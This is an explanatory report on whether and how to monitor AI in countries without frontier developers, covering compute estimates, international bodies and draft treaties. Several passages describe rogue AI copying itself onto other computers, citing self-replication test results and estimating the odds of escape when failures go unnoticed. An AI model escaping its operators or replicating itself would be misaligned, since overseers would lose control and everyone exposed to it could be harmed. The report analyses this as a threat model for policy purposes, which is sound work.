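# Monitoring AI development in countries without frontier AI

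## The proposal and the terms it uses

In August 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) proposed that every country, including those with no advanced artificial intelligence (AI) of their own, should pass laws on AI and accept international monitoring of it. He made the proposal in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, which he wrote for the National AI Advisory Committee, a group of experts that advises the US president. Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. The statement is about two pages long, and most of it concerns talks with China and a network of laboratories for defence against dangerous AI. Only two sentences cover countries without advanced AI, and they leave open what there is to monitor in such a country, who would do the monitoring, and why the country would agree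 to it.

Bengio proposed starting with talks between the United States and China, which he called the "immediate and primary action". The two governments would agree on common principles and standards for managing and monitoring the risks of AI, and on a way to revise them as research advances. They would also promise not to use powerful AI in military attacks or to destabilise each other's government and economy. After that, he thought, it would be easier to bring in the G7 (a group of seven large industrial democracies) and other strategic countries, friendly or not, and then the rest of the world through organisations such as the UN. Countries without AI capabilities belong to this last group.

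He justifies including them in half a sentence, saying that the Internet, computer viruses and biological viruses "are not much bound by national borders". Nine days earlier, in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) had told a US Senate subcommittee he feared that people could use AI to help design a pathogen or malicious software, and that a capable enough system might escape its operators' control and copy itself onto computers elsewhere. If such harm can start anywhere and reach everyone, a country without rules leaves all the others less protected. How closely AI resembles a virus depends on the activity, and the comparison needs testing before anyone bases a treaty on it.

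In return, Bengio offered "some of the benefits of the AI advances" to the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, which differ widely in computing power. His example was help with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, the targets on poverty, health and other matters that UN members set for 2030. The offer included no specific sum of money and no right to chips or models. In his Senate testimony, Bengio called for minimum standards for the whole world, with national regulators to enforce them and "the pressure of commercial barriers" to bring reluctant countries along. He also asked for a treaty and a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He gave little detail about either the benefits or the barriers.

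*Monitoring* means the continuing collection of information about AI activity in a country. *Verification* is the narrower task of checking whether what a government or company has declared is true and complete. *Frontier AI* means general-purpose models with capabilities at or near the best that exist at a given time. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines the term similarly. A *country without frontier AI* is one where no developer trains such models, even if it hosts large data centres.

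The models these definitions cover change over time. A model that led the world in 2024 is no longer frontier AI, but it is as capable as it was then, and anyone with a copy can still use it. The term "without frontier AI" therefore indicates that a country is behind the leaders in AI development, but it is a poor guide to what people there can do with AI.

### Training, running and fine-tuning

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. The developer starts with random values and feeds the model text split into short pieces called tokens, often words or parts of words. The model predicts the next token, and software measures the error and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce it. After trillions of predictions, the parameters hold much of the information in the text. The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks with checkable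 results, such as mathematics and programming.

Each step is simple, but there is an enormous number of them. Engineers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A common rule of thumb for training is:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, that comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40 per cent of that. A single chip would therefore need about 500 years, so developers run thousands in parallel, with fast links between them. The largest models take far more compute (processing power) than this example. The compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

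The chips are scarce partly because few factories can make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips.

Running a trained model takes much less compute than training it. The usual estimate is two operations per parameter for each token, or 140 billion FLOP per token for the model above, and a handful of chips can serve a university department or a small ministry. But the compute needed grows with the number of users, so a company with hundreds of millions of customers needs vast numbers of chips just to answer them.

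Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model, for instance on medical records in a local language or on material its original developer deliberately left out. It uses the same procedure as the original training but far less text. With 100 million tokens, the formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the same model, or 1/150,000 of the compute used in the original run. The person doing it needs a copy of the model's parameters. Copies are free for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A country that is far from being able to train a frontier model may therefore still be well able to adapt a strong one that a foreign company has released.

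### Where the computing power lies

Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports a much lower level of resources in Africa. According to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, researchers and developers across the continent have access to fewer than 1,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that does most AI work), an average of under 19 for each of its 54 countries. Gill's figure measures access, so it is not a full count of the hardware in Africa. It could exclude, for example, a commercial data centre that local researchers cannot afford to use.

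Other countries have a good deal of hardware but no frontier developer. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now require a licence, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule doesn't give the number of chips in any of the five countries, but it indicates where US officials expect foreign clients to rent computing power. Brazil and Indonesia belong to the Global South, as Laos does, but what there is to monitor in them may be quite different from what there is in Laos. Norway and Finland are rich and also have no frontier developer, so they fall into the same category.

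Three invented countries help to distinguish these cases. Their AI hardware is measured in H100-equivalents, each with the processing power of one H100 chip. Country A has 16, close to the African average that Gill's figure implies. Country B has 2,000. Country C hosts 50,000 and rents them to foreign clients. The table shows how long each country would need if all its chips worked on one task at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

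| | Country A (16) | Country B (2,000) | Country C (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | about 2 hours | minutes or less | minutes or less |
| Train that model from the beginning | about 31 years | about 3 months | about 4 days |
| Carry out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | about 500 years | about 4 years | about 2 months |

The bottom row represents a very large run, but 10²⁶ is only a round number, and developers exceed it as their budgets grow. The times are also optimistic, because no country can devote all its chips to one run and large clusters lose time to faults. But the gaps between the columns are so wide that more realistic assumptions would hardly change the comparison.

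Countries A, B and C formally have the same status, but a rule that made sense for Country C would be absurd for Country A. Country A will not train anything close to a frontier model with its own chips, though it can adapt someone else's model in a few hours. Country B is a harder case, because a determined government there could train a model of respectable size from scratch if it shut out all other users for a few months. Country C has no frontier developer of its own, but its hardware could support a very large training run for a client whose engineers never enter the country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists this as a weakness of checks that rely on the location of chips or on tracing their shipment, because a developer can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction.

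### International bodies in December 2026

Several new international bodies and dialogues deal with AI, but none of them carries out inspections. The UN has two. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who write an annual report drawing together existing research. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, over a strong objection from the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, as Mills reported. To build support for that session, the General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December, according to Biometric Update. China has set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries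 signed its founding agreement in July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and the number of founding members has since risen to 38, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

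Bengio's first step has only just begun. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These steps fall well short of the common monitoring standards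 and the commitment to keep powerful AI out of military attacks that Bengio asked for.

The wider group of countries has not waited for the two powers to finish. WAICO's members held their first summit in Beijing, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Mills says the organisation emphasises technology transfer and development. This is much of what Bengio offered the Global South, but WAICO's version has no inspectors.

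An international body with verification powers has been proposed but does not exist. In September, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a call for control of frontier models. Twenty-two leaders signed it, including those of Canada, Australia and Germany, but the United States and China did not. The signatories want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards and cited the IAEA as the example for verification (Biometric Update).

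UN members already disagree over far milder texts. In late November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft that affirms the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and supports the Panel and the Dialogue. The vote was 79 to 57, with objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The full Assembly takes up the draft in December, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Voting against the draft did not necessarily mean opposing monitoring. Canada called its objections mainly procedural, and Norway voted against the draft two months after its prime minister had helped launch the call for verification.

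## Deciding which countries and activities to cover

Bengio's remark about borders compresses an argument with three premises:

1. Serious harm from AI crosses borders, wherever it begins.
2. Dangerous AI could arise in any country or pass through it.
3. If only some countries regulate AI, risky activity will move to the rest.

The conclusion is that every country needs an AI law and international monitoring. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, gives similar reasons to doubt that national rules are enough. No country has a monopoly on AI development, the risks are global, and governments hesitate to adopt strict rules for fear of falling behind.

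All three premises could be true without the conclusion following. An inspector may learn nothing new in a country with almost no AI hardware, even if its people are very exposed to attacks from abroad. It therefore matters which countries and activities each premise gives a reason to monitor.

### Testing the premises

Cross-border harm is the easiest to establish. WannaCry, malicious software that spread in May 2017, infected computers in about 150 countries within days, and its makers needed no advanced AI. A pathogen designed with AI's help would travel with its carriers like any other. But plenty of AI harm stays within one country. If a ministry uses a faulty model to decide who gets a pension, the country's own citizens suffer, and foreigners have no obvious claim to inspect the model. The case for international monitoring is therefore limited to AI that helps with cyberattacks or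 biological weapons and systems that might escape their operators' control, and the location of the victims doesn't show where to send inspectors.

The claim that dangerous AI could "arise in or pass through" any country combines two possibilities with very different likelihoods. Of the three invented countries, only Country C has the hardware for a very large training run. Dangerous AI could pass through a country much more easily, because anyone with a few good chips can adapt a released model and misuse it.

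The gap in training will narrow for any fixed level of capability, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed halves every year. A training run that would take Country B four years today would take one year if it started two years from now, and three months if it started four years from now. Country A would have to wait about nine years before it could train that model in a year. The frontier would have moved on by then, but the existence of better models elsewhere doesn't make a model that can help to make a weapon any less dangerous. Progress on safety would not remove the problem either. In *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, Bengio warned that even if researchers knew how to build safe superintelligent AI, it is unclear how anyone would stop others from building dangerous systems.

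There is some evidence that AI activity moves to countries without rules, but also a reason to expect the reverse in some cases. The US export rule of November 2026 was a response to Chinese firms' use of chips in third countries. Those firms were avoiding export controls, though, and a company might not go to the same trouble to avoid safety tests. Companies that want European customers often apply EU standards everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more, which CeSIA and others call the Brussels effect. Other governments may also copy the EU's laws. The Brussels effect works on companies that want to sell in Europe, but hardly at all on criminal groups or governments with secret projects.

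Activity can only move to countries that are suitable for it. A developer who wants to avoid a rule on large training runs needs tens of thousands of chips, a reliable power supply and fast connections, which Country C has and Country A doesn't. A group that wants to run a modified model for fraud can choose from far more countries.

### How far AI resembles a virus

Bengio's mention of computer and biological viruses invites a comparison with AI itself, which holds for some features and fails for others.

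The resemblance is closest in copying. A trained model is a file, and anyone who has it can make an exact copy at almost no cost. In the common 16-bit format, the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section takes up 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 20 minutes. But running the model requires suitable hardware, in this case at least two H100s per copy. Country A could run about eight copies at once.

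Unlike influenza, open-weight models spread mostly because people choose to download them, usually for good reasons. But in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that once such models have dangerous capabilities, it is impossible to prevent bad actors from using them. A government can isolate infected travellers and vaccinate the people around them, but it has no comparable way to recall a file that thousands of people have already saved.

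A model that could copy itself onto new machines would be much more like a virus. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well models perform the tasks this would involve. The success rate rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. But the institute ran these tests in controlled settings, without the full range of defences a model would meet on the open internet. It also instructed the models to perform the tasks, so the results do not show what models would do unprompted.

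A model's success rate on single tasks also overstates its chance of completing the whole job. If replication took five independent steps and a model managed each one 60 per cent of the time, it would complete all five in about 8 per cent of attempts. But over 20 such attempts, it would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, provided nobody noticed the failures. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps aren't independent and defenders do notice things. Still, the risk implied by a 60 per cent success rate depends heavily on how well people guard the computers involved. An escaped model would also need chips to run on, so even Country A matters slightly, as a possible host for a few copies.

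Frontier models differ from new viruses in where they can originate. A new virus can emerge wherever people live close to animals, or in any laboratory that handles pathogens, and health officials can't know in advance where that will be. Frontier models come from a small number of large sites full of rare hardware, which most countries would have to import. Officials therefore have a good idea of which countries to watch, and most countries are not among them.

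Models change after release when people deliberately modify them. Fine-tuning, one way to do this, has become very cheap. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, describe a technique that cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, little enough for a single chip. They also caution that many small models trained on a stronger model's answers copied its confident style but not its knowledge, although one with better training data, Orca, came closer to the original. Fine-tuning a released model is thus an unlikely way to overtake the frontier. Removing a model's safeguards is a more modest aim because it doesn't require making the model more capable.

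Some AI activities are harder to detect early than a disease outbreak, and others are easier. Doctors notice an outbreak because patients have recognisable symptoms, and laboratories can then sequence the virus and compare samples across countries. AI misuse often leaves no such trace, because a fraudulent email or a piece of malicious code may look the same whether a person or a model wrote it. But large-scale training is easier to spot than the emergence of a new virus, because it takes months, a lot of electricity and a large order of chips.

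The comparison with disease therefore supports monitoring the spread and misuse of AI in every country, since people can copy and adapt models almost anywhere. It gives much weaker support to monitoring the creation of frontier AI everywhere. Uranium enrichment would be a closer parallel for frontier development, because both depend on scarce equipment at a limited number of sites.

### Which countries' efforts decide the outcome

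Protection from these dangers is a global public good because everyone benefits from it and nobody can exclude a country that contributed nothing. Such goods differ in how far they depend on every country taking part. In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) sorted them by whose effort decides the result, using examples ranging from asteroids to polio.

With a *single best effort*, one capable country or small group can supply the good for everyone, as with deflecting an asteroid. The world's protection equals the largest effort any country makes. With a *weakest link*, it equals the smallest. Polio is the standard example, because a virus that survives in one country can return to the others. With an *aggregate effort*, the contributions add up, as in cutting greenhouse gases. With *mutual restraint*, states agree not to do something, and the good exists only as long as those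 able to do it hold back.

The difference matters a great deal for small countries. A reviewer of Barrett's book, in a piece also titled *Why Cooperate?*, mentions Monaco and Montenegro, which emit so little greenhouse gas that other countries could limit climate change without them. But other countries could not eradicate polio without the help of a small country where it was still spreading. Many people who call for universal AI rules treat AI like polio. Abungu and colleagues open their paper by quoting the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind: "global AI governance is only as good as the worst governed country". This is a pure weakest-link claim, and it fits some AI risks much better than others.

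In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) divides catastrophic AI risks into "destructive chaos from weak actors", concentration of power among strong actors, and loss of control to rogue AIs. He treats all three as global, but they depend on different countries.

Chaos from weak actors, such as criminals or terrorists with a modified model, comes closest to being a weakest-link problem, since attackers can work from whichever country polices them least. But a lax country lowers the protection of others without reducing it to its own level, because victims can repair their software, banks can block payments, and police elsewhere can arrest accomplices. For common crimes such as AI-assisted fraud, aggregate effort is probably the better description, because each country that prosecutes offenders removes some of them.

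To avoid losing control of a new and very powerful system, the developers and governments who could build one must practice mutual restraint, holding back until they can do it safely. Country A can't build one, so it has nothing to restrain. Among the countries that can, the least careful one might decide the outcome for everybody. If a system had already escaped and was copying itself, far more countries would matter, because any country with poorly guarded chips could shelter it. Containment would then be a weakest-link problem, much like polio.

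Preventing concentration of power also requires mutual restraint by the strongest states and companies, and inspecting Country A would not help. Governments without frontier AI still have a strong interest in someone inspecting those states and companies. Safety research, by contrast, depends largely on the single best effort. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to control advanced systems and publishes it, everyone can use the result. But a published method protects nobody until developers adopt it, and that again requires many people to act.

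### The case for concentrating on a few countries

A sceptic could accept nearly all of this and still say that monitoring countries without frontier AI is a poor use of effort. Bengio himself describes control of these technologies as "extraordinarily concentrated" in *National and International Security in an AGI Context* (2024). If the main danger comes from the most capable models, and developers in the United States and China make most of those, their governments can do more about it than the other 191 UN members combined.

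The supply chain strengthens the sceptic's case. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely, and its plan relies on the small number of companies that make AI hardware. Besides TSMC's hold on manufacturing, the team points to the American firms, above all Nvidia, that design most of the chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest features, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. The team argues that if China, the United States and their close allies acted together, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so the stock outside the group would lose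 value over time.

The sceptic's argument also covers released models, which may seem like an exception. Every dangerous open-weight model starts with a developer who decides to publish it. On this view, a rule for the few companies able to make such models would apply before publication, whereas thousands of officials in other countries would be trying to control copies afterwards.

Covering every country also has practical drawbacks. If an international body divided its inspections equally among Countries A, B and C, Country A would get as many as Country C, despite having 0.03 per cent of the chips to Country C's 96 per cent. The burden in Country A would fall on a handful of officials who have other work to do. Negotiations would also take longer with every government that joined, and the most reluctant could insist on weaker rules for all. The Russian draft had already divided UN members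 even though it contained no monitoring.

This case is strong for frontier training, but the conditions it depends on may not last. CeSIA warns that efficiency gains will weaken controls based on compute, and that export controls can backfire. It cites American satellite technology, where the US share of the market fell from 73 to 25 per cent in a decade of restrictive rules while China built up its own industry. The few governments in charge would also have to agree with each other. A rule on future releases would not affect capable models that people have already downloaded, and chip suppliers cannot control those copies or the people who misuse them.

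### Why apparent bystanders matter

Abungu and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper that some countries in the Global South could affect whether dangerous AI emerges, contrary to the assumption that the region is marginal. They give four reasons: developers might train models in data centres there, workers there rate models' answers as part of training, programmers there can fine-tune released models, and governments there help to write treaties.

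The argument about data centres still broadly holds, but some of its details are out of date. In 2023 the three researchers counted a site of 10 megawatts as large enough for a leading model, and they could point to several in the Global South. Such a site powers roughly 7,000 H100s, which would need over a year to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But they also reported that Amazon and Microsoft each planned more than a gigawatt of capacity in India, over a hundred times as much, and they noted that training depends far less than everyday use on being close to customers. That is a good reason to cover India, Brazil or Malaysia, but it has little bearing on Laos. They also concede that American regulation is probably the main way to control the leading companies, with host governments helping through inspections and penalties for failing to report.

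The point about human feedback is weaker. Companies in Kenya, Uganda and India have supplied workers who label data and compare models' answers. Abungu and colleagues suggest that higher minimum wages and taxes on this work would make advanced AI more expensive to build, but they admit that rich developers may pay the extra cost or switch to methods that need fewer people. Better pay may be good for the workers, but an inspector in a labelling office would learn very little about how dangerous the finished model is.

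Their argument from diplomacy is stronger. In 2001, after pressure from a group of African and other developing countries, members of the World Trade Organization agreed that governments could let other manufacturers make patented medicines without the patent owner's consent. The same governments could help strengthen or weaken international AI rules. Abungu and colleagues warn that if these governments come to believe very advanced AI is essential to their development, they may support weaker rules and compete to host the training. This is a much stronger reason to give Country A a vote and a share in drafting the rules than to send inspectors there.

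A later paper, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), starts from the danger to these countries themselves and describes six kinds of harm from systems that foreign companies are building. Automation could remove the cheap-labour advantage that many of these economies rely on. Foreign powers could supply AI weapons to armed groups, as some reportedly did with drones in Sudan. Governments could use AI to watch and silence opponents. The other three are manipulation of users, the dominance of Western values in AI systems, and mass death if developers lose control of their systems.

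According to the December 2024 paper, governments probably could not prevent these harms by acting alone. People can get around a national ban on an online service, and the data centres that run it may be in another country. The paper also reports that, when it appeared, no regulator in the Global South was known to have investigated the use of AI in its society. Bengio wanted to know what was happening in countries without frontier AI, but officials in those countries need to know what developers under US or Chinese jurisdiction are about to release. An agreement that only collected information from Country A would leave its government as badly informed as before. It could also do harm, because a government could use a national register of who runs which models to find its critics.

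### What non-parties can do to an agreement

The MIRI Technical Governance Team gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong when countries stay out of an agreement. They believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, so a single reckless project in a country outside the agreement could cause disaster even if every member is careful. Readers who think the danger is smaller will accept less intrusion to prevent it, but most of the team's points also apply to more modest agreements.

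The obvious danger is that a non-party builds a forbidden system itself. If it seemed close to success, other governments might abandon the agreement and join the race. Getting that far would take a lot of hardware, so both concerns apply mainly to Country C, and perhaps to a future Country B. Research into better algorithms takes fewer chips and could reduce the size of the cluster that a dangerous project needs. However, the team expect a country short of compute to take many years to cancel out the parties' advantage.

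Other problems arise even if a non-party has no ambitions of its own. Companies or agencies from a party could secretly move research to a place where nobody checks. Firms in a non-party, with no compliance costs, could charge less than their competitors, who would then lobby their own governments against joining. Somebody also has to monitor every country that stays out, even the harmless ones. That expense is greatest at the start, when few parties share it, and it deters small states most.

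Yet the team conclude that the agreement could still work if only some countries adopted it. They call it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join early, and they expect smaller ones to follow once the founders have paid for much of the groundwork. So even people with an extreme view of the danger don't think the agreement has to wait for Country A.

Of these problems, researchers relocating is the hardest to handle with chip controls. Few people know how to advance frontier AI, and the team fear that if even some of them moved to a non-party, its projects would benefit disproportionately. They propose that each party forbid its people and organisations to fund, host, supervise, teach or equip banned research anywhere in the world. Someone who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Officials would interview researchers and place auditors in selected organisations.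 Whistleblowers would get protection and, if necessary, asylum. The parties would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for a rogue project to hire.

Paying people to do something else seems the least harmful of these measures. A ban on teaching or publishing would require a very precise definition of forbidden research, since the same paper on efficient training can help both a frontier laboratory and a university that can't afford many chips. Governments in the Global South also work hard to bring their emigrant scientists home, so they would have reason to refuse a rule that treated each return as suspicious. The team gives no example of an AI researcher who moved to escape a safety rule, and draws its comparison from nuclear research. An expert without hardware is also limited unless they can rent computing power elsewhere. Parties could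 reasonably start by watching for teams that relocate with money or access to large clusters, rather than tracking individual researchers' careers.

### Coverage by route

Negotiators could decide what to cover in a given country by listing the ways it might become involved and checking which are open to it. All three invented countries need some coverage for misuse and incidents, but only Country C needs close attention to frontier training from the start.

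| Route | Country A (16 chips) | Country B (2,000 chips) | Country C (50,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign developers offshore | Sixteen chips are of no use for training a large model. | A client who rented everything could train a mid-sized model in about three months. | A client could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. |
| Diverted chips | An order for thousands of chips would suggest that the buyer means to resell them. | A few hundred extra chips could pass as normal growth. | Several thousand could disappear from the stock unless someone checks the count. |
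| Released models | One person with access to the chips could adapt a strong model in an afternoon. | Many groups could adapt and run models at the same time. | Clients could run modified models for millions of users around the world. |
| Relocating researchers | New arrivals could share their knowledge but would have to rent computing power abroad. | A small expert team with government support could get much more out of the existing chips. | A team would find enough hardware for frontier training if it could rent a large share. |
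| Incidents that arrive from abroad | The government needs someone to receive warnings and a foreign partner to call for help. | Operators of the larger clusters need to receive the same warnings quickly. | Operators must be able to shut out a hijacked or escaped system before it uses their chips. |

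## Choosing the kind of regime and how it is enforced

After deciding what to cover in each country, the designers of a monitoring regime still have to decide who does the checking and what happens to a government that refuses to cooperate. A treaty could send international inspectors into data centres. A standards body could assess each government's laws and leave the inspections to national officials. Or the few countries that supply AI chips could decide who gets them, without an international body.

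### A treaty with inspectors

The MIRI team whose worries about non-parties appear above has drafted a complete treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades, while people kept using existing AI. The team estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, developers in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The team therefore wants the agreement to cover countries that have no frontier developer today.

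The United States and China would found the agreement and form its Executive Council. The Council would set policy, appoint the head of a technical body and approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a suspected site. Both members must agree to every Council decision, and either can veto the technical body. They may admit other powerful states. The remaining parties can recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but amendments take effect as soon as the Council agrees on them. Country A would have no vote on Council decisions and would not pay into the regular budget, which the Council's members fund.

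A treaty can provide for inspections with a less lopsided Council. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a different version of the text, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers. Under this version, every party votes at an annual conference and pays a share of the budget, on a scale derived from the UN's. The Council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries elected by region. A challenge inspection needs a majority, so the five permanent members would need at least three other votes to approve one.

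The two versions also differ on secrecy and on how training runs are approved. With the two-member Council, the technical body would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments. Any medium-sized training run would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so either could stop a university in Country B from training its own model. In the version with elected members, the international agency would keep information about declared runs confidential unless it found a violation. A run could start without approval if the agency had neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days.

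Under either version, the government of a country without frontier AI would have to ban large training runs and, within 120 days, register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a facility open to inspectors. It would update the register every 90 days and give notice before moving chips. A national agency would keep in touch with AI researchers and penalise forbidden work. The government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours if the Council called a challenge inspection, which could happen up to 20 times a year. Country A's 16 chips are just within the limit, so the rules on declared facilities would not apply to it unless a seventeenth was installed at the same site.

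Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to governments that stayed out. Selling them other chips would require authorisation if the chips were at least as advanced as the 28-nanometre generation, which dates from around 2011 and is common in cars and network equipment. A non-party could therefore have trouble importing ordinary electronics. It could still rent monitored computing power in a member country, although Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could cut off both this and its access to AI models over the internet.

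Leaving would be harder than never joining. A departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable all its larger clusters and any advanced chip-making equipment. Country B would lose its 2,000 chips even if it had bought them before it signed.

### From sanctions to force

The draft has a series of responses to suspected violations:

1. A government with a concern notifies the other country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself.
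2. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, the Council can gather more evidence and approve a challenge inspection.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the measures in the next step.
4. Parties can take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres.

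Protective Actions are supposed to be a last resort, after trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But a party may skip those steps in an emergency, and it doesn't need permission from the Council, which reviews the action only afterwards. The targets can be parties, non-parties or private groups, so a party could attack Country C's data centres because of something a foreign client did there.

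An obvious objection is that strong states would be coercing weak ones. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join once they understand the danger, with benefits to encourage them and sanctions for those that still refuse. They accept that the United States and China would have an outsized say, because no agreement could work without them. They also argue that the present course is worse, since a successful private project could leave superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. This is a reasonable defence of having a treaty, but a weaker one of the two-member Council, because the version with elected members has the same inspections and gives small countries a vote.

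The legal objection is harder to answer. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other. The main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 and argue that defence against superintelligence may have to be pre-emptive. Many lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen. Far fewer accept it against a danger that is still developing, and a training run is hard to describe as an armed attack. Parties might be able to consent in advance to action on their own territory, but they can't consent on behalf of a country that never joined, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

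Scher and colleagues respond in part that states already behave this way. They cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges and was reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, and the air strikes that both countries carried out on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases are good evidence that powerful states will use force against a technology they fear, but they don't make that use of force legal. Scher and colleagues also mention North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and kept building nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions.

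Governments could also act on mistaken evidence. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over stockpiles of banned weapons that nobody found afterwards. AI could be harder to judge, because a data centre can look much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. The draft's definitions increase the risk, because they count anyone who trains above the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they intended.

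The proposed safeguards are the quick procedure for explanations, a public statement of the targets and the conditions for stopping, a ban on annexing territory, and the Council's review. The authors add that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, so it is better to write the conditions down. Explicit rules may well restrain some governments, but the two-member Council decides by consensus, so the United States could probably block a finding against itself if it had carried out a mistaken attack.

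None of this can work unless the United States and China agree, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will doesn't yet exist. They sketch a gradual route that starts with joint declarations and confidential exchanges between the two countries. Other countries would begin by volunteering information about their data centres, and binding limits would come later. Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

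### An agency that grows in phases

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would introduce inspections more slowly and let frontier development continue. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts with national laws that make companies report their largest training runs, protect their models from theft and share safety tests. An International AI Agency would then harmonise these laws and check that governments apply them. The agency would grow out of AI safety institutes like the UK's. These institutes would run the first joint tests and strengthen their network, and governments would work out common safeguards at the AI summits. The agency would monitor compliance only after these steps, and would try out inspections of data centres last.

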